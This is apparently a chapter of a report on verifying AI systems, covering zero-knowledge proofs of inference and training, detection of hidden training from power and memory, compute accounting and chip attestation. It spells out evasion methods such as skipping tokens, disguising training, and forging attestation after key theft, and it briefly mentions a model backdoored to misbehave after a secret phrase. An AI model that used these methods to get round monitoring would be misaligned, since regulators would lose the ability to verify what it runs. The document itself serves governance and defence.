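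Anthropic compared proving with running vLLM, a popular program for running models, on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time across all the runs and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. In this comparison, vLLM only read the texts. Writing an answer takes more time per token, so the ratio should be lower for a service that writes long answers.

For a service that handles 10 million requests a day, each 1,024 tokens long, proving every request would keep about 1,080 H100s running continuously and use up the commitment in less than two days. Proving one request in a thousand, chosen at random after the service has committed to its answers, would take slightly more than one H100. Random selection therefore makes the cost reasonable for a large company, although recomputing the same sample would still cost far less.

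Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists several limits of the prototype, drawn from Anthropic's technical report. The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and works only for mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture. An observer who timed the proofs might also learn something about the weights, a risk the developers did not address in this version.

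An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to the same report. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when working in batches, but it has not yet reached customers. Anthropic labels the code an unmaintained research artefact and has not announced plans to use it with its Claude models.

### What the developers proved in Lean

Mistakes in proof systems can go unnoticed for years, as in the Zcash case. To guard against them, FlashProve's developers proved that the protocol has the three properties of a zero-knowledge proof: completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. They wrote the mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

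They also wrote a checking program in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The Lean program is slow, so they wrote a faster one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always will. An inspector can reduce the risk of relying on the C++ program by running the Lean program on a disputed proof or on a random sample of proofs.

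The program that creates the proofs has no formal guarantee either. If the checking program works properly, a mistake in the proving program cannot make a false statement pass, but it could stop an honest operator from producing a valid proof, or weaken the masking and leak the weights. The operator therefore has more reason than the inspector to worry about this program.

Lean also can't check whether the developers stated the right theorem. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, about a separate project, explains that people have to check by hand that a formal statement matches its intended meaning, which can mean reading a thousand lines for a full cryptographic protocol. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code all describe the same system, but it provides a visual tool to help outsiders compare them.

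### Why none of 192 ordinary replies matched

FlashProve normally proves that one token is the whole-number model's top choice to follow a given text. The operator can also have it check every token of a reply, and the developers found no measurable difference in speed. But Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from an ordinary floating-point service matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. The developers got this result by comparing the tokens directly, without making full proofs.

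The main reason is that small rounding differences add up over a long reply. On two sets of ordinary text, the whole-number model and the 16-bit original gave different most likely next tokens at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions. If their predictions differed independently at 2 per cent of positions, a 100-token reply would match completely about 13 per cent of the time, and a 500-token reply about once in 24,000 times. Many services also pick tokens partly at random, which would cause further mismatches.

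The 192 failures therefore show that an honest company can't run its usual service and expect exact proofs of its replies. FlashProve has a looser setting that accepts tokens below the top choice, within limits the user sets. A reply that passes is plausible for the committed model, but another model may have produced it. Some of the fingerprints used for recomputation have the same weakness.

Solberg avoids the mismatch by serving customers the whole-number model. His software runs it about as fast as an ordinary compressed model when serving one customer, and at 79 per cent of the compressed model's speed when serving 32 at once. His proofs cover whole replies, including the random choice of tokens and the point where the reply stops. Quality falls slightly. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B answered 81.8 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with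 83.2 per cent for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.0 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent.

Evaluators would then have to test the whole-number model, since that is the one customers use. A company that already serves compressed models might accept the loss, but it would also have to replace much of its tested software.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to proving a whole-number substitute for the model. An honest company can't produce a proof if its normal service diverges from the substitute. The failure also leaks information, because it depends on numbers hidden inside the model. In Song's design, the normal service records its intermediate results as it runs. The company later commits to them and proves only a random sample of the steps, each within an agreed allowance for rounding.

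This design permits a lot of cheating at its default settings. Song acknowledges that an operator could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. A cheat who exceeds the limit survives each random check at most half of the time. The operator can retry in private, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and uses 105 checks in each of three groups:

2⁶⁴ × 1/2¹⁰⁵ = 1/2⁴¹

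or less than 1 in a trillion. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth would take 691 checks per group and about 6.6 times as much work.

Song defends the method mainly by arguing that cheats who want to save money usually change everything, for example by sending the whole request to a smaller model. That is reasonable for commercial fraud, but a saboteur might need to change only a few words. The tests are also small, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has yet to complete the mathematical argument that this faster version keeps the weights secret.

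### Following one path through the model

Anchuri and colleagues reduced the operator's extra work from minutes to milliseconds by giving up exact proof. The operator commits to the model's trace, a list of all the numbers the model's internal units, or neurons, produce while working out an answer. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple function. The inspector checks a few neurons.

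Checking neurons at random doesn't work well. When the researchers compared traces from different models, the discrepancies usually appeared only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would miss them. They therefore check the calculation of a random output neuron, then that of one of the neurons that fed it, and so on back to the input. A forger would need a trace that starts with the real question, ends with the false answer and is consistent along most paths between them.

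In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method always distinguished models that behaved very differently. The researchers also tried and failed to forge traces, for example by adjusting the numbers step by step until they fitted. A cleverer forger might still succeed, whereas a sound proof system also rules out unknown attacks. The guarantee covers only models with substantially different behaviour, so a slight fine-tune could go undetected. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights and internal numbers, so the method is unsuitable for repeated use on secret weights.

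### Two servers and a referee

The same paper describes a protocol for two servers that run the same model but report different answers. A referee asks both for their results halfway through the computation. If those results match, the computations diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The referee keeps halving the range until a single step remains, then calculates that step to find out which server is wrong. For a computation of a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds.

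The referee does very little work, but the protocol fails if both servers give the same false answer. Honest servers must also get identical results, so they would need to control the rounding differences that complicate recomputation. For a secret model, the hardest part is probably finding a second server, which would need a copy of the weights. If the same company owned both servers, the inspector would have little reason to believe that at least one was honest.

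### Hidden test questions

Pal and colleagues use multiparty computation, in which several computers work on scrambled data that none of them can read alone. The customer scrambles a prompt and hides three test tokens in it at random positions, arranged so they don't affect the rest. The service runs the model without knowing which tokens are the test. It returns the model's scores for every possible next word at each position, and the customer compares the scores at the three hidden positions with a list prepared in advance.

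The scores can distinguish a model from slightly altered versions of it. Honest runs on different set-ups differed by at most 11 on the researchers' measure, while a single step of fine-tuning caused a difference of at least 471 and 8-bit compression caused one of at least 3,499. The researchers recommend a threshold of 15 to 20. For one pass of Llama-2-7B, the method was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof available to them.

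A service can still cheat by leaving out some of the customer's tokens and hoping that none is a test. In a prompt of 100 tokens, including the three tests, leaving out half the tokens would go unnoticed about 12 per cent of the time, and leaving out one would go unnoticed 97 per cent of the time. Skipping one token saves the service little computation, but it could reverse the meaning of the prompt if that token is the word "not".

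A trusted party also has to prepare the list of correct scores. The researchers assume that the weights are public, so their design hides the customer's question rather than the operator's model. It suits customers who already use multiparty computation to keep their prompts private, but not inspections of a secret model, where the weights must stay hidden.

### Proofs of training

A proof of training has to cover both the model's answers and the adjustments to its weights, over a huge number of steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each step and fold the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. It also describes proofs of particular claims, which take less computation. An operator can prove that they added the promised random noise to protect people's data, or that the finished model reaches a claimed score on questions the auditor chose. Proving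 the score takes the same amount of computation however long the training lasted, so the proof can't show how much computation the operator used for training.

Tests of complete proofs remain far from the scale of leading models. A system called zkDL proved training steps for image networks with tens of millions of weights. VeriLoRA handled a model with 13 billion weights, but only for a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each step took about 250 seconds to prove, so 1,000 steps would take almost three days. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a full training run would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a 90-day run on the same chips would take more than 120,000 years.

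Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose to avoid this cost by proving only a random sample of steps. Their plan works as follows:

1. Before training, the operator commits to the model's architecture, the data and the starting weights.
2. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network cables separately hash the data passing between servers.
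3. The auditor picks a step at random. The operator repeats it on his own chips, using stored weights.
4. The operator proves in zero knowledge that the repeated step matches the hashes and that sampled calculations within it are correct.

Without the network devices, the operator could invent a consistent record of training that never took place. The auditor never sees the weights or the data, and the proof covers the chips' real floating-point arithmetic. The paper also proposes that operators prove running totals, such as the amount of computation so far, so that a regulator could enforce a limit before training ends.

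The scheme is projected to add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run, excluding the cost of creating the proofs. Most of the increase comes from making the chips add numbers in the same order every time, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent on a model with 7 billion weights spread over eight H100s.

Nobody has built the whole system. The authors list 13 open problems and expect a working prototype to take about three years. Their first design covers only the initial training of models that use all their weights for every token. It excludes models that use only some of them, such as Llama 4 Maverick, as well as later training by trial and error and runs spread over several data centres. One common way of dividing a model among chips would lose 64 to 89 per cent of its communication speed under the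 settings now available for making results repeatable, so the authors would need to write new software for that method.

Random sampling is also unlikely to catch a rare change. If an operator swaps in different weights at only one of a million steps, 300 challenges have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. The plan is therefore more promising for confirming roughly how much computation a run used than for ruling out a single deliberate change.

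### The right weights are not necessarily safe weights

In the opening case, FlashProve could let customers check whether the model answering them is the one that was tested. Evaluators could ask for a proof with each test answer and publish the commitment those proofs match. Customers could then check their own answers against that commitment. As Ticong points out, a customer who gets the commitment only from the company being checked has no independent evidence of which model the commitment belongs to.

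The evaluators would still have to decide whether the model is safe. An operator can prove that the model produced a dangerous answer as easily as a harmless one. If a model were trained to misbehave after a secret phrase, proofs of its outputs would be valid whether or not someone had typed the phrase. A proof also covers only the tokens the operator chose to have checked. With FlashProve, a truncated reply still passes as a shorter reply, even if the missing part contained a warning.

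A proof also doesn't account for the operator's other work. Song notes that it shows only that the operator holds a valid record of the computation, not which chips performed it. The operator could create the proof later and in another building. He could prove every answer his service gives while thousands of other chips train an undeclared model.

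## Experiments in detecting undeclared computation

To find an undeclared training run, an inspector needs evidence of the chips' activity that is independent of the operator's records. Researchers have looked for this evidence in the chips' power draw and free memory. An inspector can also compare the work the chips could have done with the work the operator declared.

### Why training has a rhythm

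During training, thousands of chips work in step. In each iteration they process a batch of examples, which takes a lot of power, then exchange results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the length of this cycle at about a second and the drop in power at about 30 per cent. The drops coincide because every chip waits for the slowest, so a meter on the building's supply records a regular rise and fall in power. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes facilities whose power falls from near its maximum towards an idle level of 20 to 25 per cent within seconds, then recovers just as quickly.

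Inference has no such regular rhythm, because customers' requests arrive at random and the software regroups them at every step. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training servers reached their power peaks together, leaving operators only about 3 per cent spare power for extra servers, compared with about 21 per cent for inference.

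On a single chip, training also causes a brief dip in current that inference does not. The dip occurs when the chip updates the weights, because this step mostly moves data in and out of memory.

### Recognising training from one chip's current

A sensor clamped around a power cable can give evidence about what a chip is computing without anyone inspecting the workload itself. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put one around the cables feeding an Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI chip, and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering training and inference with 17 open models of 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling.

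The researchers reduced each trace to 30 features, mostly describing how strongly the current fluctuated at different frequencies. They used these to train two random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees. One separated AI from other work, and the other separated training from inference. Classification was correct 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in the training data.

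They then disguised training as inference in four ways and recorded another 680 traces. The table shows how much of the training the classifier detected, with ranges reflecting the variation between models.

| Disguise | Trained on undisguised work only | Also trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting each weight update into chunks | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% |
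| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Training only a small add-on, mixed with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp also added a rule that checks for the dip left by a weight update, and this raised detection of the last disguise to at least 98 per cent. They designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so this result is weaker evidence that the rule would catch new disguises.

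They compare their results with those of an earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari, which used readings from sensors built into the chips. That study reported an average accuracy of 98.2 per cent across 20 families of disguise, but only 42.6 per cent on the hardest. Software under the operator's control reads those sensors, so a dishonest operator could replay old readings from permitted work. The inspector's own clamp avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

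A classifier that is accurate in one experiment may not work in another. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from the same type of chip. The classifier trained on disguises detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also misclassified every sample of prompt-reading as training. The one trained without disguises misclassified only 2.4 per cent of those samples, but it missed one of the three runs entirely. The studies used different recording equipment and workloads, which may explain part of the disagreement.

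### Comparing a chip with its own declared work

In Kimpson's alternative, the inspector records the chip's current while it does only declared work, then looks for anything that differs from these recordings. This requires no examples of cheating. To hide training, an operator has to make it resemble the declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

Kimpson tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings and a small model of 168 million weights. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between bursts of inference, typically within three seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds.

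The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time.

The method also depends heavily on the reference recordings. If the inspector forgets to record one kind of declared work, the alarm usually sounds whenever that work runs, so he notices the mistake. A corrupted reference is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. The inspector uses part of the reference to set the alarm threshold, and Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of those recordings hid one of the disguised runs completely. The monitor still raised no alarm during declared work and caught undisguised training more than 99 per cent of the time, so neither test would have revealed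 the problem.

Kimpson compares this to the problem of finding a genuine reference warhead. The inspector has to make sure nothing else runs during the recording, and should later test the monitor with hidden training that closely resembles the declared work. The recording should also cover more than one session, because a reference made from a few minutes on one day flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

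An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. In the experiment, harmless non-AI work set off the alarm almost continuously, so an inspector would have to investigate before accusing anyone of training a model.

### One meter for a whole data centre

Putting a clamp on every chip would take a lot of work, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied a single meter on a data centre's supply, using simulated power readings.

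The frequency of the training beat drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a program that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. A method borrowed from sonar follows the signal as it moves. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the strongest path through the frames, with a penalty for jumping between frequencies. When the drift was moderate, this method detected every simulated training run, while a fixed-frequency test detected 23 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for both.

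The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. A meter that averages over a full second would miss almost all of a one-second beat, because each reading would cover a whole cycle.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm of training, and only one evaded detection for long. In that one, the operator varies the number of examples per iteration so much that no steady rhythm remains. The strongest version hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute samples without slowing the chips. But the uneven batches made learning less efficient, so a small test model needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same quality.

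Combining samples over a day caught 87 per cent of the best-hidden runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent for the whole day. Sampling for longer would not expose most of the rest, because at some rhythms the disguised runs looked almost the same as inference in nearly every sample.

These figures depend on the simulation's accuracy. Published measurements support its model of training, but the researchers built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real readings. An operator could install batteries that charge and discharge with each iteration, so that the meter records a flat line. The inspector would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. If the rules allow some training at the site, the inspector could not tell from a beat alone whether it came from the permitted run or a secret one.

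### Why a blunt sensor can be better

In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Matthew Mittelsteadt (2021) had already proposed monitoring the electromagnetic radiation that military systems such as drones give off as they run code. After inspecting a drone, an inspector would attach a sensor and record a "dictionary" of its normal emissions. Any pattern not in the dictionary would prompt another inspection. Mittelsteadt cited research that had detected malicious software in this way more than 99 per cent of the time, but warned that ageing circuits, power lines and radar could change the readings. Kimpson's method applies much the same idea to the electric current in a data centre.

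Mittelsteadt saw the signal's lack of detail as an advantage, because the emissions would reveal a change without revealing the code. *AViD Workshop 2026* makes the same point about power sensors in agreements between countries, where fear of leaking commercial secrets would be greatest.

The choice of sensor strongly affects how quickly its readings could leak a model's weights. A sensor that takes two 16-bit readings a second could leak at most 32 bits a second, so a 2-terabyte model would take about 16,000 years to leak even if every bit recorded revealed a bit of the weights. At 10 million readings a second, it would take about 28 hours. Real readings contain far less information about the weights than this, but Gargiulo and Kulp list attacks in which researchers used finer readings of physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks.

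Even a slow meter can leak some confidential information. How fast the training signal repeats depends partly on the size of the model and its batches, so a rival might learn something from it. The two sides could limit this risk by agreeing to use the slowest sensor that is accurate enough. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with about 39,000 readings a second as with 10 million.

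Network traffic should also show training's repeating pattern, since the chips exchange data in every iteration. Baker and colleagues propose using network taps to check this traffic against the declared work.

### Filling the memory

A chip can't run a hidden model without holding at least part of it in memory. In a proof of erasure, an inspector sends the chip enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a chip that returns it all from its own memory must have overwritten whatever was there before.

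A challenge-response check tests whether the data is still there. The inspector sends a new random number, and the chip has to hash it together with the stored data and reply before a deadline. The operator can't prepare the answer in advance because the number is new, and the deadline leaves too little time to fetch the data from somewhere else.

Suppose a chip has 80 GB of memory. It can read and hash that memory at 2,000 GB a second, and fetch data from the rest of the server at 50 GB a second. The operator moves some of the inspector's data elsewhere in the server to make room for hidden work. When the challenge arrives, the chip can fetch the missing data while it reads the rest.

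| Space used for hidden work | Time to read the data on the chip | Time to fetch the missing data | Earliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 ms | – | 40 ms |
| 2 GB | 39 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 10 GB | 35 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| 40 GB | 20 ms | 800 ms | 800 ms |

With a deadline of 60 milliseconds, the operator can hide at most 3 GB on each chip. That is enough for a model with 1.5 billion weights of two bytes each, but the operator would have to spread a trillion-weight model over more than 600 chips.

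The result depends on the speed of the fastest link. If a neighbouring chip could supply data at 600 GB a second, the operator could hide 36 GB and still meet the deadline. The inspector would therefore have to challenge all the linked chips at once, so that none had room for another's data. The inspector would also have to know how much memory each chip has, because a chip with a secret extra 16 GB would pass.

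A chip full of random data can't do useful work, and once the check is over, the operator could load 80 GB of something else in 1.6 seconds. A more practical scheme would fill only the space the declared job leaves free. If the job takes 60 GB, the inspector fills the other 20 GB with random data and challenges the chip at random moments. An operator who had overwritten that data would need 400 milliseconds to bring it back, while reading it from the chip takes 10 milliseconds. The inspector would still need another method, such as recomputation, to confirm that the other 60 GB held the declared job.

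*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Mauricio Baker has proposed basing verification on such challenges or on proofs of erasure. The discussion was about systems that would not need new data-centre hardware.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, built a working memory check that times a hash to tell whether data is in the chip's own memory or has to come from outside. They also tested challenges that occupy the chip's processors, such as multiplying large random matrices. Answers arrive later when the chip is busy with something else. They designed the tests for inspectors who trust neither the chip nor the server around it, but they present the results as signs of activity and don't claim that the tests would withstand every determined cheat.

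### Accounting for all the computation

Compute accounting sets a limit on hidden work without identifying it. The inspector calculates the most the declared chips could have done, then subtracts the declared work that he has confirmed:

hidden work ≤ number of chips × peak speed × time − declared work

An A100, an older Nvidia chip, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a site with 100,000 of them could perform about 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the declared work accounts for 60 per cent of these, a hidden run could have used at most 3.2 × 10²⁵. A former US rule required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A secret run of that size would take at least three months at this site.

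The limit is looser if the hidden work uses lower-precision numbers, because an A100 processes 8-bit integers twice as fast. The three months would shrink to about six weeks, although *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* considers 8-bit integers unsuitable for training a leading model from scratch.

A bigger problem is that honest programs rarely reach peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data. The unexplained remainder can therefore be large even when the chips are busy all month. The inspector can get a tighter limit by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs on the same type of chip and timing them. If all the declared jobs would need 95 per cent of the available time, at most 5 per cent is left for anything else. But an operator could write deliberately slow programs so that the declared jobs appear to fill the available time. Baker and colleagues say that estimating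 how efficiently a given job could run is an unsolved research problem.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* tested whether an inspector could use electricity consumption to detect undeclared computation on A100s, and found that the energy per operation varies too much. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. Someone hiding computation can run the declared work on numbers that need little energy, let the inspector assume that they needed the most, and use the difference for hidden operations that take as little as 0.51 trillionths of a joule each. This leaves enough energy for about two hidden operations per declared one.

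The researchers demonstrated the trick with pairs of runs that used the same total energy. One of the cheating runs hid work equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity. In theory, a run could hide more, depending on what else the inspector knows.

| What the inspector knows, adding one item per row | Hidden work he can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
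| Energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two tested AI workloads | 7.1% |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its background power was not at its lowest | 5.9% |

The first figure exceeds 100 per cent because it measures capacity in 16-bit operations, and the hidden work could use the faster 8-bit format. The second applies only if the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. Without the clock speed, the figure stays near 100 per cent, and the researchers know of no method ready for use that would reliably reveal it. The last two figures assume that the hidden work resembles the tested workloads.

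All the measurements come from energy counters built into individual chips, and the paper does not extend the detection limits to a whole site. If the best limit, 5.9 per cent, applied to a site with 100,000 chips, the equivalent of 5,900 chips could still run in secret.

### Chips at undeclared sites

None of these methods can find chips at an undeclared site. A power meter has to be connected to the building, and an inspector can only challenge the memory of chips he knows about.

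Compute accounting can give false reassurance because it starts from the declared number of chips. Suppose the operator in the A100 example has another 10,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse. The accounts for the declared site could balance while the warehouse performed almost 10²⁶ operations a year.

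## Digital seals in use: attestation, signed weights and public logs

In attestation, a chip signs a report of what it has loaded, so an inspector doesn't have to install and guard a sensor, as they would to measure the chip's power. Apple and Google already run services that rely on such reports, and Nvidia has started to require a related check from some customers abroad.

### An attestation, step by step

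Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how the process works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. From these the chip derives a private key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control.
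3. The inspector sends a new random number. The chip puts it in a report with the hashes and signs the report. An old report would contain the wrong number, so the operator can't reuse one.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the values he expects.
5. If everything matches, he sends his data, encrypted so that only this machine, running this software, can read it.

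The attested software runs in a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts the environment's memory with a key that it creates at each start and destroys at shutdown, so the machine's owner can't simply read the memory.

A machine usually loads a model's weights after it has started, so the attested program has to hash them as well. The program can add that hash to the report, or load only the weights the evaluators tested. Either way, the inspector compares hashes without seeing the weights.

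The comparison is useful only if the inspector knows what the expected hash stands for. Trask and colleagues recommend publishing the source code and compiling it so that it always produces an identical file. Anyone can then rebuild the program and check the hash. If the operator has substituted another program, one honest person who does this can expose the mismatch.

### Whom the inspector has to trust

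Attestation lets the inspector distrust the operator, but only by trusting other people.

| The inspector trusts | What could happen if he is wrong |
|---|---|
| The chip's maker to keep its signing keys secret | Someone could forge a report for a machine that isn't genuine |
| The maker's design and lowest-level code, which is secret | A hidden flaw could let the operator read the protected memory |
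| Whoever examined the published software | The hashes could match a program that copies data out |
| Whoever has physical access to the machine | An attacker could extract keys from the hardware |

Trask and colleagues consider the secret code tolerable partly because every customer gets the same version, so an operator can't use it to target one victim.

An inspector may have to trust several manufacturers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a research system in which Intel's software checks the main processor and a remote Nvidia service checks the AI chip. Both companies are American, so a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have to trust certificates from firms that answer to the government he was inspecting.

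### Models too large for one chip

Confidential computing, the industry's name for running programs in such environments, adds little overhead on a single AI chip. Trask and colleagues cite less than 5 per cent for the H100. But an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 2-terabyte model from earlier would need at least 25 of them. The chips would constantly exchange intermediate results, and every link between them would need protection too.

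*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reported that in April 2025 the available systems did not yet support work spread over several AI chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* reported that size was still a problem in May 2026. Nvidia had announced in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin racks would extend the protection across 72 linked chips. A rack of that size has ample memory for a 2-terabyte model. If the protection works as announced, size will be less of an obstacle for inference, but the protection still would not cover training runs that fill whole buildings.

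### Apple's servers and Anthropic's design

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 and opened it to iPhone users that autumn. When a phone can't handle an AI request, it sends the request to one of Apple's servers. The phone first checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears in a public append-only log. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can examine it and offers rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws.

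Here, users' phones check the server automatically, millions of times a day. But Apple makes the phone, the server and the server's chip, and it runs the log. The public log is therefore the most valuable part of the design for someone who distrusts Apple. To run a version that spied on users, Apple would have to publish that version's hash or bypass its own phones' checks. Apple built the system to protect users' data. An evaluator who wanted to know which model had answered would also need the attestation to cover the weights.

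Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design that would also protect weights. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a small program called the loader, which decrypts them, passes them to the AI chips and returns encrypted answers. A separate key server releases the decryption key only after checking the loader's attestation. The rest of the inference software can change often without putting the weights at risk, because it never handles them unencrypted. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed.

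Some AI chips don't fully support confidential computing, and Anthropic found no well-established way to share encrypted memory between the main processor and the AI chip. It therefore planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and part of the software. The company called the work early research and made no promise about future products.

The design mainly protects Anthropic against intruders. An outside inspector would gain little from it if Anthropic ran the key server, because Anthropic would decide which software to trust. Anthropic was also exploring a version in which other parties check the code and run independent key servers. That version would give an inspector real control, because a loader running unapproved code could not get the key.

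### Tests that hide both the model and the questions

Evaluators often want to keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train a model on them. But a developer can read any questions sent through its ordinary service, and few developers will give evaluators the weights so they can run the test themselves. In a trusted execution environment, the developer can load the weights and the evaluator can load the questions without either seeing what the other has loaded.

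The 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic was small, though Harack cited it as evidence that the approach could work at scale. Trask and colleagues report that it ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, both the model and the data were public. The trial therefore tested the procedure without putting either side's secrets at risk.

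A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind in August. The non-profit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, on a single H100 in Google's cloud. MLCommons, an industry consortium, supplied the questions, which no model had processed before. They covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

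Both sides check the environment's attestation before uploading anything, and the environment runs only code that both have approved. But the code may contain trade secrets too. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code. The environment guarantees that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an agreed list. These functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, can't send data outside. The evaluator therefore knows that the hidden code can't leak the questions, even without knowing exactly what it calculates.

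The pilot fell short of this plan in three ways. Google's software used proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to check its hash. Finally, the pilot relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation.

The last gap matters most. Trask and colleagues argue that confidential computing is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against the customer. In the pilot, Google both owned the model and provided the cloud, and AVERI's questions had to be hidden from Google. AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted the arrangement. It was still much better than using the ordinary service, where Google would have received the questions in readable form. In the pilot, someone at Google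 would have had to deliberately subvert the system to read them.

The paper gives no scores, so we learn little about the model from the pilot, but it is evidence that two organisations will entrust real secrets to such a system. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs. Both should take less work in later evaluations, which can reuse the contracts and much of the reviewed code.

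Others are working on similar arrangements. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, describes an audit in which the weights stay inside a "verifiable clean room". The research group EleutherAI worked with OpenMined on a way for outsiders to examine a model's private training data. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides.

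### When the attacker has the machine

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys from up-to-date processors, in some cases including keys used for attestation. They could then produce attestation reports that passed as genuine, and they showed that the attack also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Other academic teams had broken similar trusted execution environments in the preceding weeks, again with physical access.

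Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop such attacks. This is a reasonable answer for most cloud customers, who worry about hackers and curious employees and don't expect a large provider to take its servers apart. But it leaves an inspector unprotected against the most obvious way to cheat, because the operator owns the building, employs the staff and can work on a server for weeks. The attacks also weaken Trask and colleagues' argument about collusion, because an operator who can extract the keys doesn't need the chip maker's help.

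A forged attestation is worse than a broken steel seal because the stolen key used to sign it keeps working. The operator could use the key every day to sign a report showing no violations while the machine did something else.

*AViD Workshop 2026* recommends enclosures that prevent physical attacks, or at least detect and record them. A simple version would be a locked cabinet with seals and cameras, as in a nuclear plant. A more ambitious one would sense an intrusion and erase the chip's keys, on the principle of Johnston's proposed seal. The chip could then no longer sign anything, so an intruder couldn't hide having opened the enclosure.

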